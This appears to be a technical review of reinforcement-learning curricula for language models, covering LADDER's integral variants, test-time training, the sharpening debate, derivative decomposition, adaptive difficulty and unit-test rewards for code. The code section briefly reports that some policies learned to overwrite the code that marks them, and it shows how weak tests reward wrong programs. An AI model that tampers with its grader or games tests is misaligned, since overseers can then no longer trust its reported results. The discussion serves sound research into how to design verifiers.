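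*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far too hard for the model, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps. The fix was to use an easier task and a curriculum, and to check before training that attempts at the same problem got different marks.

In the LADDER run without variants, accuracy reached as much as 3% and then fell to 0%. If groups with no success caused no update, accuracy should have stayed where it was. One possible explanation is LADDER's second reward, which encourages the policy to use the answer tags. When eight wrong answers differ only in whether they have tags, the tagged ones score higher. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a small bonus produces full-sized advantages. The updates would then train the policy to produce tags without improving its integration. Simonds and Yoshiyama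 do not test this.

Most RLVR training sets already contain problems of mixed difficulty, so a purpose-built tree of variants should also be compared with ordinary training. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), ordinary training made some hard problems solvable without special variants, but left most unsolved. The paper tracked 147 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 300 to 400 steps of GRPO, the model could solve about 24% of them within eight attempts. It then stopped improving, and more than three-quarters of the problems were still unsolved after 1,200 steps.

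### The MIT Integration Bee

The second experiment used the 2025 qualifying test for the MIT Integration Bee. MIT students get 20 minutes to solve 20 integrals, and most score between 15% and 30%. About 14 correct answers qualify a student for the final.

Simonds and Yoshiyama used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's written reasoning. They generated 9,000 variants from the qualifying tests of 2010 to 2024, asking for 70% easier problems and 30% of equal difficulty. They stopped at two levels of variants because those at the third level were trivial and no longer related to the originals. None of the 2025 questions appeared among the variants. Training raised the average score over three runs from 50% to 73%, an increase of between four and five questions.

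The gain is smaller than Llama's, but the test is better in one respect, because the researchers did not pick its questions to suit the model. However, the test has only 20 questions, so each is worth 5 percentage points, and repeated runs cannot correct for an unusual set of questions. The researchers also did not include a run that trained on the past examination questions without variants. The untrained model already solved half the test, so plain GRPO would probably have had many mixed groups to learn from. The 23-point gain therefore shows that practice on integrals helped this model, but not how much of the gain required variants.

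### Practising for a single question

Simonds and Yoshiyama used what they call test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) on the questions that the trained model still got wrong. For each question, they generated about 800 variants, trained the model on them for 100 steps, and restored its earlier parameters before the next question. With TTRL, the model solved three or four more questions, which raised its score from 73% to 90%. The successful runs needed 3 to 30 steps.

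With TTRL, a question counted as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point during the 100 steps. This rule is generous because a model that solves a question 2% of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, without any learning. But Simonds and Yoshiyama also compared TTRL with 100 plain attempts by the LADDER-trained model, and TTRL solved more questions.

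The comparison is still uneven because TTRL used far more computation. The batch size was 128, so 100 steps involved at least 12,800 attempts at variants for each question. Even a question that TTRL solved after 30 steps took about 3,800 attempts. A fairer baseline would let the trained model attempt the question itself several thousand times and use the verifier to pick out any correct answer.

With TTRL alone, the original 7B model solved none of the questions that LADDER and TTRL together had enabled it to solve. LADDER's broad practice therefore seems to have prepared the model for TTRL's focused practice. Simonds and Yoshiyama leave open whether TTRL alone could achieve the same result with more computation.

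The any-attempt rule also makes false positives more likely. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100. Simonds and Yoshiyama say that they tested for success numerically during TTRL, but also that they checked the final MIT results against the official solutions. That check would remove such errors from the 90% score.

In March 2025, *LADDER* compared its results with those of GPT-4o, which scored 42%, and OpenAI's o1, which scored 80%. It cautions that o1 had no numerical checker, and o1 had no practice on each question either. *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025) later tested nine models on 317 graduate-level definite integrals, and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ did better than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. Every model's accuracy fell sharply on the hardest problems. The models in both comparisons are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published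 an independent rerun of LADDER on integrals.

### Ten attempts cannot show that an ability is new

Simonds and Yoshiyama interpret the Llama result as "genuine acquisition of mathematical abilities". Their main evidence is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a problem is correct. Before training, the model's pass@10 was 2%, far below the trained model's score of 82%.

Two different models could each have a pass@10 of 2% on 100 problems. One might solve two of the problems every time and never solve the rest. The other might have a 1-in-500 chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the first model would still score 2%, while the second would score 87%. To reach 82% through training, the second model would have to become more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, while the first would have to learn to solve problems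 it never could before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR mostly makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often, while losing some of the rarer ones. This is known as sharpening. The paper compares models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for example, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

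Guessing could inflate such results, because a model that answers a question hundreds of times may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. A reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposes counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right, and argues on that basis that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. Guessing is less of a problem for indefinite integrals, since a model is unlikely to guess a whole formula, although a 1% tolerance would accept some nearly correct ones.

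The number of attempts matters because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. "New" can therefore only mean new within a realistic number of attempts.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present the clearest case against the sharpening view in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. Solutions had to be programs in a syntax the researchers invented, so no model could have seen it before. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training it with ordinary GRPO made no progress.

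They then rewarded each program according to the fraction of test cases it passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, so they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. A success rate too low to show up in 128 attempts may still be above zero, but going from there to solving the whole family of problems is hard to call sharpening. LADDER's verifier gives no partial credit for an antiderivative, so the early rewards have to come from easier variants of the problem.

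*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained very small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They trained the models first on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then with GRPO on problems from one of several ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

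On problems within the original range, GRPO improved single attempts but not pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve before GRPO, did raise pass@128, both on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. Training on problems far beyond the model's range did not give the same gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds ability when the first stage has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but not out of reach. They recommend looking for problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within several, and repeating the search as the model improves. The experiments used models with only 100 million parameters and one narrow kind of problem, so the boundaries may be less clear for other models and problems.

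LADDER's variants are one way to find problems at that edge, but it is not clear that undergraduate integrals were new to the Llama model. Its training text probably included a lot of calculus, which makes sharpening plausible, though with a pass@10 of only 2% it may also have learned something new. Sampling the untrained model 1,024 times on each of the 100 test problems would help to decide. A program could mark all of these roughly 100,000 attempts, but with so many it would need a much tighter tolerance than 1%.

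A later experiment did measure a curriculum with a large budget of attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, they took 10 problems that the model first solved after little more than 32 attempts and 10 just past the limit of 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems and then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Across five models, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

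This result shows that training can expand what a model solves within a fixed budget, but the model had outside help from worked solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher's solutions can add new reasoning patterns. The result therefore does not establish LADDER's claim that a model can make this gain with only easier problems and a verifier.

### Two questions that stayed unsolved

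LADDER and TTRL together left two of the 20 MIT questions unsolved. One was

$$\int \frac{e^{2x}(x^2+x)}{(xe^x)^4+1}\,dx$$

The solution uses two ordinary substitutions, and the difficulty is seeing that they can be combined. Setting $u = xe^x$ gives $du = (x+1)e^x\,dx$, so the numerator becomes $u\,du$ and the problem reduces to $\int \frac{u}{u^4+1}\,du$. Substituting $w = u^2$ then gives $\tfrac12\arctan(x^2e^{2x})$.

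The other question has a cube root containing a fourth root, which contains a fifth root, and so on forever:

$$\int \sqrt[3]{x\sqrt[4]{x\sqrt[5]{x\cdots}}}\;dx$$

The exponents of $x$ add up to $\tfrac13 + \tfrac1{3\cdot4} + \tfrac1{3\cdot4\cdot5} + \cdots$. Recognising the series for $e$ shows that this sum is $2e-5$, so the integrand is $x^{2e-5}$, which takes one line to integrate.

The Llama model's failures followed a similar pattern. Simonds and Yoshiyama report that it had trouble with integrals that need several techniques or an unusual substitution. They suggest that the model learned individual techniques from the variants but not how to combine them. This would make sense if simplifying a problem often removes one of the techniques it needs.

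Studies of other tasks disagree about whether reinforcement learning can fill this gap. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that needed two skills together. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), however, found that models could learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning after training on the basic ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found transfer in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle longer lists of numbers and unfamiliar expression structures, although some lopsided structures remained difficult.

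The mixture of training examples may account for part of the disagreement. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples and then practised by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning improved the models substantially on these chains if the worked examples included chains of two problems, but brought no improvement if they covered only single problems, even though the models had all the separate skills. For LADDER, this suggests keeping some variants that have simpler functions but still need two techniques. For the first unsolved question, one such variant is the integral of $(x+1)e^x/((xe^x)^2+1)$, which keeps the substitution $u = xe^x$ and ends in a plain arctangent.

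## Other ways to build the easy end of a curriculum

LADDER uses a language model to write easier versions of an integral, but some turn out harder than the original. A designer has more control over difficulty when using the rules of calculus to split a problem into parts, using a program to generate problems at a chosen difficulty, or cutting an existing solution into steps.

### Taking a derivative apart

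Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, trained models to differentiate instead of integrate. Differentiation has a rule for every way of building up a formula, and each rule reduces the problem to smaller derivatives. For a function inside another function, the chain rule is

$$\frac{d}{dx} f(g(x)) = f'(g(x))\,g'(x)$$

so differentiating $\sin(x^2)$ involves differentiating $x^2$ on the way. Verify-RL accepts a subproblem only if it meets three conditions:

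1. It is simpler than its parent. The measure is nesting depth, the largest number of functions stacked inside one another. Powers count as functions, while sums and products add nothing, so $x^2$ has depth 1 and $\sin(x^2)$ has depth 2. The two halves of a sum may be as deep as the sum itself.
2. Its derivative appears in the parent's derivative, as a factor or as a term.
3. It is a part of the parent that the chain, product or sum rule picks out.

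Qasim and colleagues give a tree that starts from $\sin(\cos(\tan(x^2)))$ and removes one function at a time:

| Function | Nesting depth | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| $\sin(\cos(\tan(x^2)))$ | 4 | $-\cos(\cos(\tan(x^2)))\cdot\sin(\tan(x^2))\cdot\sec^2(x^2)\cdot 2x$ |
| $\cos(\tan(x^2))$ | 3 | $-\sin(\tan(x^2))\cdot\sec^2(x^2)\cdot 2x$ |
| $\tan(x^2)$ | 2 | $\sec^2(x^2)\cdot 2x$ |
| $x^2$ | 1 | $2x$ |

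Each derivative is a factor of the one above it, so a policy that can solve one row needs to find only one new factor to solve the next.

Products are a counterexample to the paper's claim that the subproblems these rules produce always meet the conditions. A product has the same depth as its deeper factor, so that factor is never simpler than the product. For example, $x\sin(x^2)$ and $\sin(x^2)$ both have depth 2. The derivative of the product is $\sin(x^2) + 2x^2\cos(x^2)$, and the derivative of the factor, $2x\cos(x^2)$, is neither a factor nor a term of that expression.

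Nesting depth also depends on how someone writes the formula. The paper's example of a depth-5 problem, $\sin(\cos(\exp(\log(x^2))))$, simplifies to $\sin(\cos(x^2))$, which has depth 3, because the exponential and the logarithm cancel.

When Qasim and colleagues applied their conditions to subproblems that a language model had written in LADDER's style, 21.6% failed at least one. Of all the subproblems, 5.8% were not simpler than the parent, 11.3% had derivatives that did not appear in the parent's, and 8.7% did not follow from a rule. But LADDER's variants were not meant to be pieces of the original problem, and a subproblem can fail these conditions and still be good practice. For example, $\sin(x^2)$ fails all three as a variant of $\sin(x^3)$, but it gives practice in the same use of the chain rule with a smaller exponent.

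### What the derivative curriculum achieved

Qasim and colleagues split 50 functions of depth 4 or 5 into 847 training problems and introduced them from shallow to deep over ten passes. They trained four small models with GRPO and tested them on 20 new problems at each of five depths:

| Model | Depth 5, untrained | Depth 5, trained | All depths, untrained | All depths, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
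| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% | 70% | 65.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-1.5B | 32% | 68% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-3B | 48% | 70% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 40% | 72% | 61.8% | 80.0% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 32% to 68% for the model with the lowest starting score. This compares the trained model with the untrained one, so it does not show what ordinary GRPO on the deep problems would have achieved. An ablation labelled "no decomposition" does not show this either, because its score of 57.0% is exactly the untrained model's.

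That missing run matters because the untrained model could already solve some of the hard problems. If it had a 32% chance of solving each depth-5 problem, about 78% of groups of four attempts, the size used here, would have contained both correct and incorrect answers, even without easier problems.

The other ablations, all on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, give the curriculum more support. Accuracy over all depths fell from 79.6% to 70.2% with the problems in random order and to 64.8% with the hardest first. It was 62.4% without the requirement that subproblems be simpler, 69.2% without the requirement about their derivatives, and 73.8% without the link to a calculus rule. Training on arbitrary easier problems gave only 60.2%, which agrees with Prakash and Buvanesh's finding that easy problems help only if they exercise the right skill. But the test had only 100 problems, so the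 9.4-point gap between ordered and random training is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

The paper also estimates that LADDER would lose about 4.8 points to invalid subproblems. The estimate is calculated as 21.6% of the total gain of 22.6 points, on the assumption that invalid subproblems contribute nothing and all others contribute equally.

### Why integrals do not come apart the same way

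Qasim and colleagues leave integration to future work, and nesting depth would be a poor guide to difficulty there. The functions $2xe^{x^2}$ and $e^{x^2}$ both have depth 2. The first integrates to $e^{x^2}$, but removing the factor $2x$ leaves a function with no elementary antiderivative.

Integration does have a sum rule, but the terms of a sum can be harder to integrate than the sum itself. For example, $e^x/x - e^x/x^2$ is the derivative of $e^x/x$, but neither term has an elementary antiderivative. Integrating an inner function also does not always help with integrating the composite function. The antiderivative of $\ln x$ is $x\ln x - x$, which does not appear in $\tfrac{x}{2}(\sin(\ln x) + \cos(\ln x))$, the antiderivative of $\cos(\ln x)$.

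The chain rule is still useful for building harder integrals from easier ones. A program could start with $\int \frac{u}{u^4+1}\,du$ and substitute $u = xe^x$, which produces one of the two MIT questions that LADDER never solved. The starting integral then serves as an easier version of the problem. A program could generate a family of integrals this way, with a controlled number of substitutions, but the method does not break down an integral that comes from somewhere else.

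### Difficulty that follows the policy

RLVE, Zeng and colleagues' system that creates integration problems by differentiating made-up functions, uses this kind of construction on a large scale. Each of its 400 hand-written environments has one program that generates problems and another that marks them. Difficulty levels in every environment start at 0 and have no upper limit. A higher level means a longer list in the sorting environment and a larger formula in the integration one.

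The system adjusts the difficulty separately in each environment:

1. Training starts with problems at level 0 only.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random between the current lowest and highest.
3. It counts correct attempts at the highest level. Once it has enough attempts there, it checks whether at least 90% were correct.
4. If so, the highest level goes up by one. In either case, the count starts again from zero.
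5. When the range exceeds a set width, the lowest level goes up as well.

With a width of four levels, for example, a policy whose highest level is 6 gets problems from levels 3 to 6. Once it reaches 90% at level 6, it gets levels 4 to 7.

The 90% threshold is cautious, since only 57% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures at that success rate. The rule also assumes that neighbouring levels are similar in difficulty. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time at one level and never at the next, the upper level gives no signal and the lower ones give little. The range then does not move, because the rule cannot insert a level in between.

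Zeng and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with fixed ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. With levels fixed at 0 to 1, the model mastered all the problems and the share of mixed groups fell to zero. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, it kept learning, but far fewer groups were mixed than under the adaptive rule. The test problems came evenly from levels 0 to 19, which gave the 0-to-20 run an advantage a designer would not normally have, but the adaptive run still did as well or better.

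They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment. Adaptive training beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 for every model, but that range was a weak baseline. When a model had reached only level 1 in an environment, 19 of the 21 levels were still above it. A fixed range chosen for each environment would have been a stronger test, though Zeng and colleagues reasonably object that nobody could tune hundreds of ranges by hand.

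RLVE's best-known result is weaker evidence about adaptive difficulty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data gained 3.37 percentage points on six reasoning benchmarks when training switched to the 400 environments, but only 0.49 points when it continued on the old data with more than three times the computation. The switch gave the model new kinds of problem as well as adaptive difficulty, and new kinds of problem help on their own. In a separate experiment, adaptive training on more environments improved results on 50 unseen ones.

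Building the environments also took a lot of expert work. Zeng and colleagues tried having frontier language models write them, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. LADDER needs one verifier for the whole subject, and the model generates the varied problems.

### Cutting a worked solution into questions

*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCRL, a method that splits a hard training problem into parts that lead up to the answer. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, uses the problem's written solution to write four questions with checkable answers, the last of which is the original problem. The model being trained sees all four together and answers them in order in a single attempt.

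A correct answer earns credit only if all the answers before it are right, so marks of 1, 1, 0, 1 become 1, 1, 0, 0. SCRL then applies GRPO's formula to each question separately and gives the resulting advantage only to that answer's tokens. An attempt that gets only the first half of the questions right can therefore earn credit even when every attempt in the group fails the original problem. Half of the attempts in each group are given the original problem without the other questions, because that is how it will appear in a test.

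One example concerns a ball that leaves a corner of an equilateral triangle and bounces off the sides. The problem is to count the starting directions that first bring it back to a corner after exactly 2,009 bounces. Reflecting the triangle over and over turns the path into a straight line across a lattice, towards a point with coordinates $a$ and $b$. The four questions and their answers are:

| Question | Answer |
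|---|---|
| How many bounces does the ball make before it reaches the point $(a, b)$? | $2(a+b) - 3$ |
| How many pairs of non-negative whole numbers satisfy $a + b = 1006$? | 1,007 |
| In how many of those pairs do $a$ and $b$ share a factor, so that the ball hits a corner too early? | 505 |
| How many starting directions are there? | 502 |

The model trained with ordinary GRPO answered 6, while the SCRL model gave all four correct answers. But the second question includes the formula that the first asks for, and the third includes 1,007, so the policy can copy these answers from the later questions. Jiang and colleagues criticise other methods for supplying hints that the policy should work out itself, but their own requirement that every question make sense alone can lead to the same problem.

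The printed solution also contains a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning. For the third question, the model counted two multiples of 503 from 0 to 1,006 and one multiple of 1,006, but there are three and two, respectively. The mistakes cancel, so its answer of 505 is still correct.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 1,024 hard competition problems and report average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

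| Model | Untrained | GRPO | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.7% | 15.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.4% | 30.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.1% | 36.4% | 38.3% |

The ablations suggest that most of the gain comes from showing the model the intermediate questions, and little from marking its answers to them. On five of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% with GRPO and 44.2% with SCRL. A version that showed the model all four questions but marked only the last answer reached 43.9%.

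Another run used the same questions as 4,096 separate problems, which is closer to LADDER's approach, and reached 41.7%. Adding more hard problems instead, for the same total, gave 41.2%. Separate easier problems therefore helped only slightly here, where GRPO could already learn something from the hard ones.

With 64 attempts per problem, SCRL solved about 41% of the problems in the three hardest benchmarks, compared with 37% for GRPO. But the untrained model also solved about 41%, so SCRL mainly avoided losing rarer solutions, a loss that Yue and colleagues had found in ordinary RLVR. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions solved 49%, but did worse than SCRL with one attempt.

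SCRL needs a worked solution to every training problem. A smaller model can write the questions, since those written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave 43.0%, but that model was also given the solutions. SCRL therefore can't replace LADDER on problems that nobody has solved.

### Mixtures that produce their own order

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that a training set with a smooth range of difficulty doesn't need its problems scheduled from easy to hard, because the policy will then progress in that order on its own.

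A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a problem of $L$ steps needs every step to be right, and that the policy gets each step right 90% of the time. It then solves 59% of five-step problems, 21% of 15-step problems and 0.9% of 45-step problems. If practice on the shorter ones raises the rate per step to 98%, its success on 45-step problems goes up to 40%. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the update from problems of length $L$ is proportional to

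$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much more probable the right next step is than an irrelevant one. The factor $\Delta^L$ makes long problems contribute almost nothing until the individual steps are reliable. The factor $1-\Delta$ reduces the contribution of problems the policy has mastered.

Their proof concerns a much simpler setting than a real language model:

- The task is to apply a list of operations, one after another, to a starting state. Only the final state earns a reward. The operations belong to a type of mathematical group (a finite, non-abelian simple group) in which order matters, and the proof assumes that applying them in the wrong order almost never gives the right result.
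- The number of possible states tends to infinity, and the longest problem grows with it.
- The model is a one-layer transformer that can already perform any single operation almost perfectly. Training changes only its attention, the part that selects which operation to apply next, and this starts with no preference.
- Problems differ only in length. Each length is a fixed multiple of the one before, all lengths are equally common, and the shortest is learnable on its own.
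- Each update uses the average over all problems and attempts, so the luck of sampling plays no part.

Under these assumptions, when the ratio between neighbouring lengths is moderate, the policy progresses from one length to the next with short delays. When the ratio is very large, the policy masters one length, makes no visible progress on the next for a long time, and then learns it suddenly.

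Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained real models to multiply. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that practised only on five-digit numbers scored zero for 1,000 steps. With an even mixture of lengths from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths roughly in order. With only three, six and nine digits, it made no progress on nine-digit numbers. They repeated the comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model, but the mixture with wide gaps went up to 18 digits while the other stopped at 10, so either the gaps or the harder target could explain its failure.

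These experiments show that a mixture can be enough, but none of the runs used a schedule, so they don't show that a mixture is better. The theory also leaves out the case where hard problems need a technique that the easy ones don't. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for integrals because a policy can learn to integrate simple fractions reliably without learning to spot that $u = xe^x$ will turn a complicated expression into a simple fraction.

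### Ordering puzzles that were already within reach

Two student projects from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning compared curriculum schedules with ordinary training. Both trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned from worked examples, on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. They used a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

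One student sorted the puzzles by how many numbers they contained and how large the target was. Training began with the easiest third, then used the easiest two-thirds, and finally all of them. The model trained on this fixed schedule got 29.9% of attempts right, compared with 48.3% for a model trained on all the puzzles from the start. Adding easier puzzles, which a program created from known solutions and gradually withdrew, raised the result to 55.3%.

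The other student moved the policy to a harder tier once its average reward was high enough. The best version scored 42.6%, against 46.8% without a curriculum. An earlier version jumped to the hardest tier at the second step, after its first batch of high scores, and ended at 0%. RLVE's rule guards against this by requiring a minimum number of attempts at each new level.

Both are small student projects tested on 50 puzzles, and the second compared runs with different training settings. A plausible reason the schedules did not help is that they held back harder puzzles that were already useful practice. In the second project, the starting model already got a third of its attempts right, so most puzzles probably gave mixed groups of right and wrong attempts from the beginning.

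### When a schedule is worth having

Supplying missing levels of difficulty seems to matter more than putting the problems in order. A policy that never solves the target problems needs easier ones, but for both the star-shaped graphs and the five-digit multiplications, an unordered mixture was enough if it included suitable intermediate problems. The student who added easier puzzles also got better results than plain training did, while the student who only rearranged the existing puzzles got worse ones.

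A schedule becomes useful when the range of difficulty is much wider than the part the policy can currently learn from. Huang and colleagues' mixtures had between two and seven levels, so a good share of the attempts fell on useful levels. RLVE's widest fixed range had 101 levels. If the policy can learn from only three of them at a time, about 3% of randomly chosen problems are useful, and a schedule that follows the policy's progress saves a great deal of computation.

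The schedule also has to measure how hard problems are for the policy being trained. A Countdown puzzle with a small target can still be hard, and a deeply nested formula may simplify to a shallow one. RLVE also relies on hand-made levels, but it moves up a level only when the policy's success rate is high enough.

Verify-RL fits this account least well, since ordering seemed to help a model that already solved a third of the hardest problems. Ordering may have helped because only 45 of the 847 training problems had depth 5, so a run in random order would have spent about 5% of training on them. If the staged run spent more of its later passes on these problems, some of its advantage came from extra practice on hard problems. A shuffled run with as many attempts at each depth as the staged run would separate the effect of order from that of extra practice.

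## Programs marked by unit tests

No practical method can prove that an arbitrary program does what its description asks, so reinforcement learning on programming problems usually relies on unit tests. A unit test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. LADDER's integrator can mark any integral, but each programming problem needs its own set of tests, called a test suite. The suite checks the program only on the inputs it contains.

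### From test results to a reward

The policy writes its program in a delimited code block. The verifier extracts the program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. This protects the training machine from programs that delete files or never stop. The sandbox should also deny the program access to the tests, because Gupta and Joshi report that some policies have learned to overwrite the code that marks them.

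The designer then has to turn several test results into one reward. A strict reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while a lenient reward is the share of tests passed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used the lenient reward on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises with about three tests each. A program that failed to run received 0, and an answer without a code block received −0.25.

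Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from before it can solve a problem. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail all three tests and the eighth passes one. Under strict marking, all eight get 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Lenient marking gives the eighth attempt 1/3. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that attempt's advantage is +2.65, the same as a fully correct program would get if the other seven scored 0.

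Partial credit is useful if the program is partway to a solution, but harmful if it has passed a test by accident. For a problem with a yes-or-no answer, a program that always returns "yes" passes about half of a balanced suite. If the other attempts crash, training pushes the policy toward that constant answer. A correct program in the same group would score higher, but by then the policy may rarely write one. Strict marking avoids this problem by rewarding only programs that pass every test, so it needs a policy that sometimes writes one. Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria training used partial credit first and then strict marking.

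### A wrong program that passes

A problem might ask for the second largest distinct value in a list, with two tests that check that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and [5, 4] gives 4. A program that sorts the list and takes the second item from the end passes both tests, but it is wrong because it counts duplicates. It sorts [5, 5, 4] into [4, 5, 5] and returns 5 when the answer is 4.

Adding [5, 5, 4] as a third test exposes this program but misses an even worse one. In all three tests the right answer happens to be the last item of the list, so a program that simply returns the last item passes them all. Writing the same numbers in a different order catches both mistakes:

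| Input | Right answer | Sort, take second from end | Take last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 4] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| [5, 5, 4] | 4 | **5** | 4 |
| [4, 5, 5] | 4 | **5** | **5** |

Now suppose that a group of eight attempts contains three correct programs, three that sort without removing duplicates, and two that crash. Their GRPO advantages depend on the tests and on the marking:

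| Marking | Correct | Sort only | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two tests | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| First three tests, all must pass | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| First three tests, share passed | +0.96 | +0.11 | −1.61 |

With two tests, the update reinforces the wrong program as much as the right one. Adding the third test corrects this under strict marking. Under lenient marking, the wrong program still scores slightly above the group's average, because it passes two of the three tests and the programs that crash lower the average.

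Tests can also reject reasonable programs when the description is vague. For example, the list [7] has no second largest value. If a test requires the program to return nothing for this list, a program that reports an error fails, even though the description allows either.

### Every new problem needs its own tests

Unlike an integral, a programming problem does not usually contain everything the verifier needs to mark an answer. If a model changes the example to "return the third largest distinct value", every expected output in the old test suite is wrong or meaningless. A program can easily generate random lists as new inputs, but it is harder to know the right output for each one. A self-made programming curriculum therefore needs trustworthy expected outputs as well as new problems.

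Only a few problems have a short test of correctness that a program can apply directly to the output. For sorting, the program can check that the list is in order and contains the same items as the original.

Designers can avoid the difficulty by choosing from problems that already have tests. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) collected about 265,000 mathematics, science and programming tasks and used the model's internal representations to select those most relevant to a target benchmark. They dropped programming tasks with fewer than five tests, which would exclude most of MBPP. On CodeElo, a competition programming benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.7% before training, 22.7% after training on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and 29.3% after training on 1,000 relevant ones. Both trained scores are inflated because each is the highest that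 the run reached on CodeElo itself. The method needs suitable problems and tests that people have already written, so it cannot supply problems at a level of difficulty that the collection lacks.

### Expected outputs from a reference program

If someone has already written a correct solution, running it on any input gives the expected output. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used this to extend the tests of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. Their system, EvalPlus, works in four steps:

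1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and writes inputs meant to cover difficult cases.
2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. Conditions that people have written for each problem filter out invalid inputs. In the example above, a condition could require at least two distinct values.
4. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the program under test on each input and compares the outputs.

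The average suite grew to 764 tests. To speed up evaluation, Liu and colleagues selected a smaller suite of about 16 tests per problem. They chose tests that together ran the same parts of the reference code as the full suite, caught the same planted bugs and rejected the same wrong programs written by language models. The small suite was almost as effective as the full one.

A mistake in the reference program produces wrong expected outputs, so a correct program can fail and one that reproduces the bug can pass. Liu and colleagues found such mistakes in HumanEval, and Gupta and Joshi put the share of affected reference solutions at 11%. The larger limitation for a curriculum is that each new problem needs a new reference solution. If the policy cannot solve the problem, the solution has to come from a person or a stronger model.

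### Puzzles that contain their own check

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, avoided the need for expected outputs by having models write programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short Python function that takes a proposed answer and returns true or false. In one puzzle written by OpenAI's Codex model, the answer must be a number $c$ such that $c + 50000 = 174653$. In another, it must be a palindrome that contains exactly 4,600 copies each of "Hello", "there" and "you!". The solver writes a program that produces an answer, and the Python interpreter checks that answer by running the puzzle function on it.

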